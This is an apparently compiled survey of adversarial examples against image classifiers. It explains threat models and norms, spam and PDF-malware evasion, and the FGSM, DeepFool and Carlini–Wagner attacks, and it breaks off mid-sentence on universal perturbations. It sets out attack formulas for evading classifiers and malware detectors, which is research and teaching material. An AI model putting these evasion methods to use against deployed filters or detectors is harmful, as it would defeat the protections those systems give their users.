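# Adversarial Examples in Neural Image Classifiers: Attacks, Defences and the Reverse-Engineering of Perturbations

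## Images, classifiers and what counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, although a person would still label it correctly. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the example of a photograph of a pig that a neural network labels an airliner after someone adds noise too faint for the eye to notice.

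Such errors matter to anyone who relies on a classifier that other people have a reason to deceive, such as a filter for banned pictures. They also interest researchers who expect no attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that machines match people on many recognition tasks but do no better than random guessing under changes that leave people unaffected, which suggests that the two reach their decisions differently. Most research on adversarial images is about computing the alterations or resisting them. A much smaller body of work involves trying to recover from the altered picture what the attacker added, which method they used, and sometimes who they were.

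### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the files store only these numbers and a label for each picture, with 1,024 bytes of red values followed by 1,024 of green and 1,024 of blue. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for larger networks, contains 150,528 numbers. Researchers usually divide every value by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1. Each picture is a point x in a space with one dimension for each number, and changing the picture moves the point.

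A classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per class. The scores are called logits, and the class with the highest logit is the answer. Stanford (2025) teaches the idea in its computer-vision course with a picture of four grey pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes: cat, dog and ship. Each class has four weights and a constant. The dog score is

1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9.

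The same sum with other weights gives −96.8 for cat and 60.75 for ship (the slide shows 61.95, which leaves out the constant). Both are below the score for dog, so the classifier labels the image "dog". A deep network stacks many layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step between them, and it also outputs a list of logits.

Finally, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, keeping the classes in the same order. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

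### The loss and its two gradients

Training requires a measure of how wrong the network's answer is, called the loss. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.61 when it is 0.01.

The loss depends on the picture x, its correct label y and the network's weights, written together as θ. During training the pictures stay fixed. An algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, a list of slopes that gives the effect of a small change in each weight, and then shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack swaps the roles. As Mądry and colleagues set it out, the weights now stay fixed and the attacker searches for a change δ to the picture that makes the loss as large as possible:

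- training: minimise loss(θ, x, y) over θ
- attack: maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, with δ kept small

An attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. It has one entry for each of the picture's 3,072 or 150,528 values. Each entry shows whether making that value brighter or darker would raise the loss, and how steeply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, note that backpropagation, which already computes the gradient for training, also computes this one efficiently.

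In the four-pixel classifier, we can read the slopes directly from the weights. Suppose that "dog" is correct. Dog leads ship by 377.15 points, and each extra unit of brightness in the first, second, third and fourth pixels widens that lead by 1.5, 1.05, 1.9 and 0.3 points respectively. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 units should therefore darken all four, although the fourth reaches black after falling by 2. This shrinks the lead by only 36.2 points, so the answer is still "dog". The attack fails because the sum has only four terms, whereas a photograph has thousands, and Goodfellow and colleagues showed that many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output of such a sum.

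### The formal definition and the size of a change

Write f(x)_c for the score that the classifier gives to class c. In the definition that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use for their public ranking of defended classifiers, an attack on a picture x with correct label y succeeds if it finds a perturbation δ that meets two conditions:

arg max_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

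The first condition is that a wrong class gets the highest score. The second limits the size of the perturbation δ to a budget ε. The attacked picture x' = x + δ must also remain a picture, with every value between 0 and 1. Many papers require that the classifier get the original x right, while others, as Carlini and colleagues observe, count any change in the classifier's answer.

The formula caps the size of the change at ε instead of relying on a person to judge whether the picture still shows the same thing. Researchers choose ε on the assumption that a small enough change cannot alter what the picture shows.

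The symbol ‖δ‖_p stands for a norm, which expresses the size of a list of numbers as a single number. The literature mostly uses three norms, which give different sizes for the same change. If the earlier four-pixel picture changes from (56, 231, 24, 2) to (59, 231, 20, 2), then δ = (3, 0, −4, 0).

- The ℓ0 norm counts the changed values: 2. (It is a norm only by courtesy, since doubling the change leaves the count as it was.)
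- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length: √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 4.

On the scale from 0 to 1, the last two become 5/255 and 4/255, and the count remains 2. For colour images, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) counts a pixel once under ℓ0 even if all three of its colour channels change, whereas other authors count each channel separately.

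The most common perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker may change all 3,072 values in the image at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps in either direction, or about 3 per cent of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

Budgets in different norms allow different changes to a picture. If an attacker changes every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker who uses that whole ℓ2 budget on one value can shift it by half its range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows. Protection under one norm therefore may not hold under another. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three norms perfectly measures how similar two pictures look to a person.

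### Threat models

A claim that a classifier resists attack means little unless it specifies which attacks. This specification, called the threat model, covers what the attacker may change, what they know and what they want. Carlini and colleagues regard it as part of the defence, because without it no experiment could refute the claim. Anyone trying to refute the claim must also keep to the threat model. If the designers claim that a defence resists ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5, defeating it with a change measured in ℓ∞ reveals something useful about its limits but does not refute their claim.

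The attacker's capability is defined by the norm and the budget, along with the assumption that the attacker can edit pixel values directly. Some limit is necessary, because an attacker without one could substitute a different picture or corrupt the network's weights. Real attackers don't have to obey a norm, and Carlini and colleagues call the restriction highly limited. They defend it as a necessary test because a classifier that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones.

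A white-box attacker knows the complete model, including its weights and any defence built around it, and can compute gradients. Black-box attackers have much less access. Some can submit images and see the class probabilities, some see only the top label, and some cannot query the model at all and must build the attack on a different network in the hope that it also works on the target. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) is among the works that call this last case "no-box". Grey-box attacks fall between the extremes, such as when the attacker knows the network's architecture but not its weights.

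The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that black-box attacks are more practical than white-box ones. Researchers still test defences mainly in the white-box setting, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows the system. A defence that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box attacks, but the reverse does not hold.

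An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, so the attacker raises the loss for the correct class y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a particular class t chosen in advance, so the attacker lowers the loss for t. The difference matters when reading success rates, because with a thousand classes, some of them nearly alike, an untargeted attack may succeed by confusing two breeds of dog. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner reported separate results for the easiest target, the hardest and one picked at random.

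Attacks with adversarial examples take place after training has finished. NIST calls attacks at this stage evasion and distinguishes them from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model during training. Backdoor attacks combine the two, since the attacker plants a pattern during training and later adds it to a test image to trigger an error. Poisoning has its own methods and defences, which fall outside the subject of adversarial examples.

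### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most of the numbers reported in this field come from two collections of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10, which Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton assembled, has 60,000 pictures in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Networks are trained on 50,000 of them and tested on the other 10,000, with exactly 1,000 test pictures per class. The pictures are tiny, so experiments need little computation, which matters a great deal when an attack has to run the network many times for every picture.

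ImageNet is far larger, with 14,197,122 pictures sorted under 21,841 concepts by August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Robustness research uses the subset made for the annual competition which that paper describes, with 1,000 classes and photographs from Flickr and other search engines. This subset has 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test pictures, according to *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026). *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) explains that researchers normally report results on the validation pictures because the organisers never published the test labels. Each photograph has only one label even if it shows several things, so a classifier gets no credit if its top answer names one of the others.

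For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues set the ℓ∞ budget at 4/255, half the figure for CIFAR-10. The attacker can change each value by less but has 49 times as many values to adjust, so the smaller budget does not necessarily make the attack harder.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave the picture unaltered, but it can be far lower. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a network of ordinary design with 94.78 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of zero.

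Nobody can measure robust accuracy by trying every permitted change to an image. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, each colour value can take up to 17 levels, so a single CIFAR-10 picture has as many as 17 to the power of 3,072 permitted variants, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues also note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method, even one that avoids trying every variant, solves the problem quickly in every case.

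Researchers measure robustness by running the strongest attacks they have and counting the pictures that the classifier still gets right. A successful perturbation proves that the classifier can be fooled on that picture, but a failed search may only mean that the attack missed one. The count treats every failed search as robustness, so for a given set of test pictures the measured figure is an upper bound, which a better attack can lower but not raise. In 2021 the top classifier in the *RobustBench* ranking for CIFAR-10 scored 66.58 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and 66.56 per cent after the classifier's designers added another. The difference was trivial in this case, but an attack with too few steps or a badly chosen step size can make the figure far too high.

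Testing with random noise can miss faults that a deliberate search would find. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the fault, whereas an attacker would search for it. Carlini and colleagues also suggest a check on the attack itself. Its success rate should rise to 100 per cent as the perturbation budget grows, because an attacker with no limit on the change can replace the whole image. If the rate levels off before that, the attack is flawed and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high.

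## The discovery and the first explanations, 2004 to 2014

Researchers first used adversarial examples against spam filters. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) date its start to 2004. They call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, when researchers started studying such attacks on deep networks.

### Spam filters and malware detectors

A typical spam filter of the time, naive Bayes, scored each word by how much more often it occurred in spam than in ordinary mail. It blocked a message if the scores of its words added up to more than a threshold. A spammer who knew the scores could therefore offset suspicious words by adding innocent ones.

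In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated this as a game in which every changed word carries a penalty and the spammer looks for the changes with the lowest total penalty that get the message through. They tested it on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages at first, and all 481 once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. When the spammer could instead replace up to 20 words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

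A filter that anticipated the spammer's best strategy missed only 93 of the padded messages, but it faced exactly the attack it was built for, and each side knew the other's costs. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue, it never settled. The filter soon counted the words the spammer had added as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they became useful to the spammer again.

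Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real attackers rarely know so much, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it. They called this adversarial classifier reverse engineering. In the later research on recovering perturbations, the defender does the reverse-engineering instead of the attacker.

These filters were linear, meaning they added up features with fixed weights. By 2010 their weakness was well known, and many researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested their detector for malicious PDF files, which used a non-linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that scores a file by its similarity to selected training files. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025 per cent of malicious files past the detector, which seemed to confirm that hope. Biggio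 and Roli explain that this attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure was no evidence that the detector would resist an attack designed for it.

Šrndić and Laskov then helped to build such an attack. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), the detector computes a score g(x), which is positive for malicious files and negative for harmless ones. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker solves

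minimise g(x)  subject to  d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how much the file has changed. The attacker computes the gradient of g with respect to the file's features, takes a small step that lowers the score, and returns to the edge of the permitted region if the step went too far. Repeating this drives the score down. The aim is the lowest score within reach, because a designer could stop a file that only just crosses the line by moving the threshold slightly.

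The experiments used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors classified each file by counting keywords in its structure. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing objects might break the file. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear SVM. The non-linear SVM took more additions to evade. Neural networks seemed far more robust only because their scores were nearly flat away from the boundary between the classes, which left the gradient close to zero and stalled the search. When Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the search objective that pulled the file towards known harmless files, the attack evaded the networks much more often.

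An attacker without access to the detector's internals did almost as well. The attacker trained a substitute on 100 files, using the detector's answers as labels, then attacked the substitute and submitted the altered files to the real detector.

The paper also contains one small experiment on images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in shades of grey. The attack made a linear SVM read a 3 as a 7 although the altered digit bore only a weak resemblance to a 7. The budget was a total change of 5,000 grey levels, or about 6.4 per pixel on average. (Biggio and Roli later described the victim as non-linear, but the original paper specifies a linear one.)

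### Changes too faint to see

In December 2013 a group working mainly at Google and New York University reported a similar attack, which they had found while trying to understand what deep networks had learned. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. The change was almost invisible, although according to Biggio and Roli the group had expected it to show up in the object or its background.

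Their attack was targeted. For a picture x and a chosen wrong class t, they wanted the shortest perturbation δ, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that made the network answer t. This is hard to solve directly because the answer jumps from one class to another instead of changing gradually. They therefore moved the requirement into the quantity to be minimised, which Carlini and Wagner write as

minimise  c · ‖δ‖₂² + loss(θ, x + δ, t),  with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

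The constant c controls how strongly the search penalises large perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues tried different values of c to find the smallest perturbation that changed the classifier's answer, since too high a value left the answer unchanged and too low a value made the perturbation larger than necessary. For each value they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses successive gradients to estimate how the function curves. The box constraint kept every pixel within its legal range. The method can settle in a local minimum, so even smaller perturbations may exist.

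They attacked several small networks trained on MNIST; AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition; and a network with about a billion weights trained on some 10 million images from YouTube. They found a close adversarial example for every picture they tried. On MNIST the average perturbation, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, or about 15 to 36 of the 255 grey levels. For AlexNet it was about 0.0065, less than two levels, which was enough to make the network label a range of photographs "ostrich".

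Random noise was far less effective than adversarial perturbations, which showed that the direction of a change mattered more than its size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but a network classified 51 per cent of them correctly.

Perturbations computed for one network also fooled others. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the other. They then computed perturbations against A.

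| Change to the test images | Size | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation computed for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Perturbation for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations pushed images only just across A's decision boundary, which probably explains why C misclassified so few of them. Once enlarged, they made C misclassify images sixteen times as often as noise of equal size did, although A and C shared no training images. Researchers later used this effect to attack networks they could not inspect.

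### What the discovery overturned

Before this, researchers commonly assumed that an accurate network is stable near its training data, giving a correctly classified picture and its close neighbours the same label. The MNIST networks with hidden layers misclassified fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary test digits, but every digit examined had a misclassified neighbour. High test accuracy did not rule this out, because it is an average over pictures from the same source as the training set, and these almost never include the neighbours that an attack finds.

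The statistician Cosma Shalizi made much the same point to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), Shalizi observes that even ten million images leave big gaps around each one, so training for good average performance does not reward continuity at small scales. Shalizi also calls for someone to try the attack on a support vector machine, which Biggio and colleagues had done a year earlier. Security researchers and deep-learning researchers were evidently not reading each other's work.

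Szegedy and colleagues proposed a partial explanation. They calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a small difference between two inputs, and found that even the first layer could magnify it up to 2.75 times. Shalizi was unpersuaded because the calculation gives only an upper bound for the network as a whole and does not describe its behaviour near a given image.

Szegedy and colleagues also guessed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so widely scattered that one lies close to every picture. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which are scattered among the real numbers in the same way. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the comparison with an imaginary classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, getting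 every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test, even though there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every number in the test.

The example shows that the two observations are compatible, but it does not explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues could only suggest that the strong non-linearity of deep networks made it possible. This guess fits badly with their own finding about transfer, since there is no obvious reason why separately trained networks should have pockets in the same places.

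### The linear explanation

A year later, two members of the same team proposed nearly the opposite. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument starts with a weighted sum like the dog score in the four-pixel classifier. If w is the list of weights, a perturbation δ changes the score from w·x to

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ.

Suppose that the attacker may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, they add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Each value then contributes ε times the absolute size of its weight, so the score shifts by

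ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n,

where n is the number of input values and m is the average absolute weight. The largest change to any one value stays at ε however many values there are, while the shift grows in proportion to n.

The two picture sizes give very different results with an average absolute weight of 0.01 and the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The last column shows the typical shift if the attacker picks each sign by coin toss, assuming for simplicity that all weights have the same absolute size. Most of these changes cancel out, so the shift grows only with the square root of n.

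| Picture | Input values | Shift with chosen signs | Typical shift with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.96 | 0.017 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 47 | 0.12 |

In a two-class model that converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, a score of 3 means 95 per cent confidence. A shift of 0.96 against the correct class reduces this to about 88 per cent, while a shift of 47 would overturn any ordinary prediction. Random noise has much less effect because its typical shift is 55 times smaller than the attacker's for the small picture and 388 times smaller for the large one.

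Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers make deep networks nearly linear because this makes them easier to train. A common building block, the rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units consists of many linear pieces joined together. If the pieces around a picture have similar slopes, an attack designed for a linear model should work on the network too.

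### The fast gradient sign method

That prediction led directly to an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture once and keeps only the sign of each entry. If three entries are 0.002, −0.5 and 0.03, the corresponding pixel values change by +ε, −ε and +ε. For a two-class linear model, no other perturbation within the same ℓ∞ budget increases the loss more. For a deep network the method is only approximate, because the gradient may change as the picture moves away from the original. The method also takes much less computation than L-BFGS, which needs many gradients for each picture.

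The field's best-known example comes from this paper. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, equivalent to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, it labelled the picture as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence, although the two pictures look identical to a person.

On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger budget of 0.25, about 64 grey levels. They justified it by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white and that people can still read them easily after the perturbation. A linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the perturbed digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified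 87.15 per cent of the perturbed images at ε = 0.1. Preprocessing had rescaled the pixel values, so this budget is not comparable with 8/255.

They also tested the idea that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets by moving a digit image steadily along the FGSM direction and recording the network's logits. The logits changed almost linearly, and the network misclassified the image over a wide, unbroken stretch. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) cites further work that found dense regions of adversarial examples rather than the isolated points expected under the pocket theory.

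Broad regions help explain transfer, because a perturbation only has to point in roughly the right direction. Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that separately trained networks all learn to resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they took digits that had fooled a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models, the softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near certain stored points. When the softmax classifier was also wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6 per cent of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3 per cent. This partly supports the proposal, but the less linear RBF network still agreed with the maxout network far more often than chance would predict.

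### The first adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried adding adversarial examples to the training data. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced some with new ones, and got the test error of a small MNIST network below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent using weight decay alone. However, running L-BFGS for every example made the procedure too slow for wide use.

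FGSM removed that obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of two losses,

½ · loss(θ, x, y) + ½ · loss(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)), y),

and recomputed the attacked pictures as the weights changed. The maxout network's error on ordinary MNIST digits fell from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, averaged 0.782 per cent over five training runs, against 1.14 per cent without adversarial training.

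Adversarial training cut the network's error on digits attacked with FGSM from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same maximum size had little effect, leaving the error at 86.2 or 90.4 per cent depending on the type of noise. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent.

The 17.9 per cent is a lower bound on the true error, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, notes that later research found that FGSM underestimates a network's worst-case vulnerability. Adversarial training became one of the main defences after researchers replaced the one-step attack with a stronger search.

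Goodfellow and colleagues tried two other remedies. Twelve networks voting together still misclassified 91.1 per cent of the attacked digits, and a classifier built on a model of how digits are generated misclassified 97.5 per cent. RBF networks were a partial exception. A shallow one misclassified 55.4 per cent of attacked digits, but its confidence in those answers was only 1.2 per cent. However, such networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that resisted attack did not fit even their training data well.

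### Objections to linearity

Tanay and Griffin found that the central calculation omits the effect of picture size on the original score. A larger picture increases the attacker's shift, but it can also increase the score the attacker has to overcome. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, both grow in proportion to n and their ratio stays constant. In the worked example above, the shift of 47 is decisive only if the correct class's lead has not also grown fiftyfold.

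They checked this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, 51 times as many, and training a linear SVM at each size. Making the SVM misread 99 per cent of the digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 in both cases, so the extra pixels gave the attacker no advantage. This is a fair test of size alone, but enlarging a digit adds no detail, whereas a real high-resolution photograph contains more detail than a small one.

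Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. A linear SVM learns to ignore the noise and weight the pixels in the right half equally. To change its answer, an attacker must turn the right half past mid-grey, at which point a person would change their answer too. So a linear classifier with thousands of inputs need not have adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had shown that such a classifier can have them, but had not explained when it does.

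Even when linear classifiers fail, they seem to fail differently from deep networks. The perturbation that fools a linear classifier on MNIST is plainly visible and looks roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7. The one that fools GoogLeNet is invisible, and even when magnified it looks like meaningless fine-grained noise.

Tanay and Griffin suggested instead that the boundary between classes tilts until it lies very close to the data. This can happen along directions in which the training pictures hardly vary, because tilting the boundary there changes the classifier's labels for almost none of them. In one calculation, a drastic tilt altered only 0.2 per cent of the classifications. They demonstrated the tilting in linear classifiers and reduced it by strengthening regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting. It remained unclear whether tilting also explains the failures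 of deep networks.

Direct measurements later counted against the strict form of the linear hypothesis. If a network were truly linear around a picture, the original and its FGSM version would lie on the same linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. A looser version of the hypothesis could still hold, since the pieces along a path may have similar slopes. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) cites evidence that less linear classifiers are no more robust, which is harder to reconcile with the looser version.

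Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network with a hidden layer and enough units can, in principle, represent a function that resists small perturbations. Ordinary training does not find such a function. Linearity alone also does not explain why separately trained networks become sensitive to the same patterns, which people barely notice. Explanations proposed from 2018 onwards focus on what those patterns are and why training favours them.

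## Stronger attacks with less access, 2015 to 2018

By 2015 an attacker could use L-BFGS, which was slow, or FGSM, which was faster but produced larger perturbations. Both methods needed the model's gradients and had to compute a new perturbation for each image. Over the next three years researchers removed these limits and showed that some perturbations still work after being printed and photographed.

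### DeepFool: a step to the nearest boundary

DeepFool looks for the closest point at which the classifier's answer changes. Its designers, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a case that has an exact solution. If a two-class classifier decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary between the classes is flat, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it is

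δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

Its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, the size of the score divided by how steeply the score changes. With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary, and the attacker moves the image towards the nearest one.

The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest boundary. In the four-pixel classifier, dog leads ship by 377.15 points and cat by 534.7. The four slopes of the lead over ship have an ℓ2 length of 2.66, and those of the lead over cat (1.3, 1.8, 2.0 and −2.0) have a length of 3.60. If we ignore the limits on brightness, dividing each lead by the corresponding length gives a distance of 142 grey levels to the ship boundary and 149 to the cat boundary. Cat is therefore almost as close as ship, despite its much lower score.

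Because a deep network's decision boundaries are curved, DeepFool works iteratively. It computes the gradients at the current image, treats every boundary as flat, steps to the nearest one and repeats from there until the classification changes, which usually took fewer than three rounds. It then enlarges the perturbation by 2 per cent to push the image across the boundary. The method is untargeted and does not guarantee the smallest possible perturbation.

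On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's average perturbation had 0.19 per cent of the picture's ℓ2 length, compared with 4.7 per cent for FGSM at a budget large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of pictures. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations were about as small as those from L-BFGS, but each took 1.1 seconds to compute, compared with more than 50 for L-BFGS. Measuring in ℓ2 puts FGSM at a disadvantage, because FGSM changes every value by the full budget. On the same CIFAR-10 network, FGSM's perturbations were about five times larger than DeepFool's in ℓ2 but only three times larger in ℓ∞.

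A weak attack can also give a misleading measure of a defence. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network further on pictures perturbed with FGSM, measurements with FGSM overstated the improvement in robustness and missed an initial loss that DeepFool detected.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the form of the targeted attack of Szegedy and colleagues, but looked for a better function f to take the place of the loss:

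minimise  ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),  with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Here f can be any function that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier outputs the target class t. Carlini and Wagner compared seven such functions, each with three ways of keeping the pixel values valid. The best gave perturbations about a third as large as the worst. Among the functions whose attacks always succeeded, the largest perturbations came from the usual training loss, which earlier attacks had used.

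The function they chose uses the logits, written here as Z:

f(x') = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x')_i − Z(x')_t , −κ ).

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If the target has a logit of 4 and the highest other logit is 9, f is 5. It reaches zero when the two logits are equal. With κ = 0, f stops falling at that point, but with κ = 10 it keeps falling until the target's logit is 10 higher than any other. A higher κ therefore produces a more confident mistake but requires a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner recommended high values for perturbations meant to fool other networks as well.

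They blamed the softmax for the poor results of some alternatives. Small changes to the picture barely affect the target's probability near the original, but affect it sharply near the boundary. They measured the gradient growing by a factor of about 500,000 between the two, so no single value of c could balance the perturbation's size against the attack's success throughout the search.

To keep pixel values legal, the attack searches over a new variable w, which can take any value, and sets

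x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1).

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Clipping values after each step would also keep them in range, but it disrupts optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.

On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when the constant c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger because the first gradient steps moved towards the target regardless of the perturbation's size. Carlini and Wagner therefore used 20 rounds of binary search, each with up to 10,000 gradient steps, to find the smallest c that worked. They also started from several random points near the picture to avoid getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

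The other two norms needed different procedures. For ℓ0, the attack runs the ℓ2 version, freezes the pixel that contributes least to its success, and repeats until it can no longer succeed. For ℓ∞, it penalises every change above a threshold and gradually lowers that threshold, because penalising only the largest change would leave the search oscillating between two pixels.

All three versions succeeded on every picture tested against Inception-v3, an ImageNet network whose inputs measure 299 by 299 pixels. The average perturbations were:

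| Target class | Pixels changed (ℓ0) | ℓ2 length | Largest change (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 48 | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| Chosen at random | 410 | 0.96 | 0.006 |
| Least likely class | 5,200 | 2.22 | 0.01 |

An ℓ2 length of 0.96, spread evenly over the picture, is less than half a grey level per value. Rounding to whole grey levels can undo a change this small, so the attack repairs the rounded picture by adjusting one value at a time. DeepFool needed an ℓ2 length of 0.91 to reach any wrong class, and FGSM reached a random target on only 2 per cent of pictures.

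The attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, but it never took more than a few minutes per image. It broke defensive distillation, then a leading defence, and became a standard test for later defences.

### One perturbation for most pictures

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack compute a new perturbation for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that changes a network's answer on most pictures. It must satisfy

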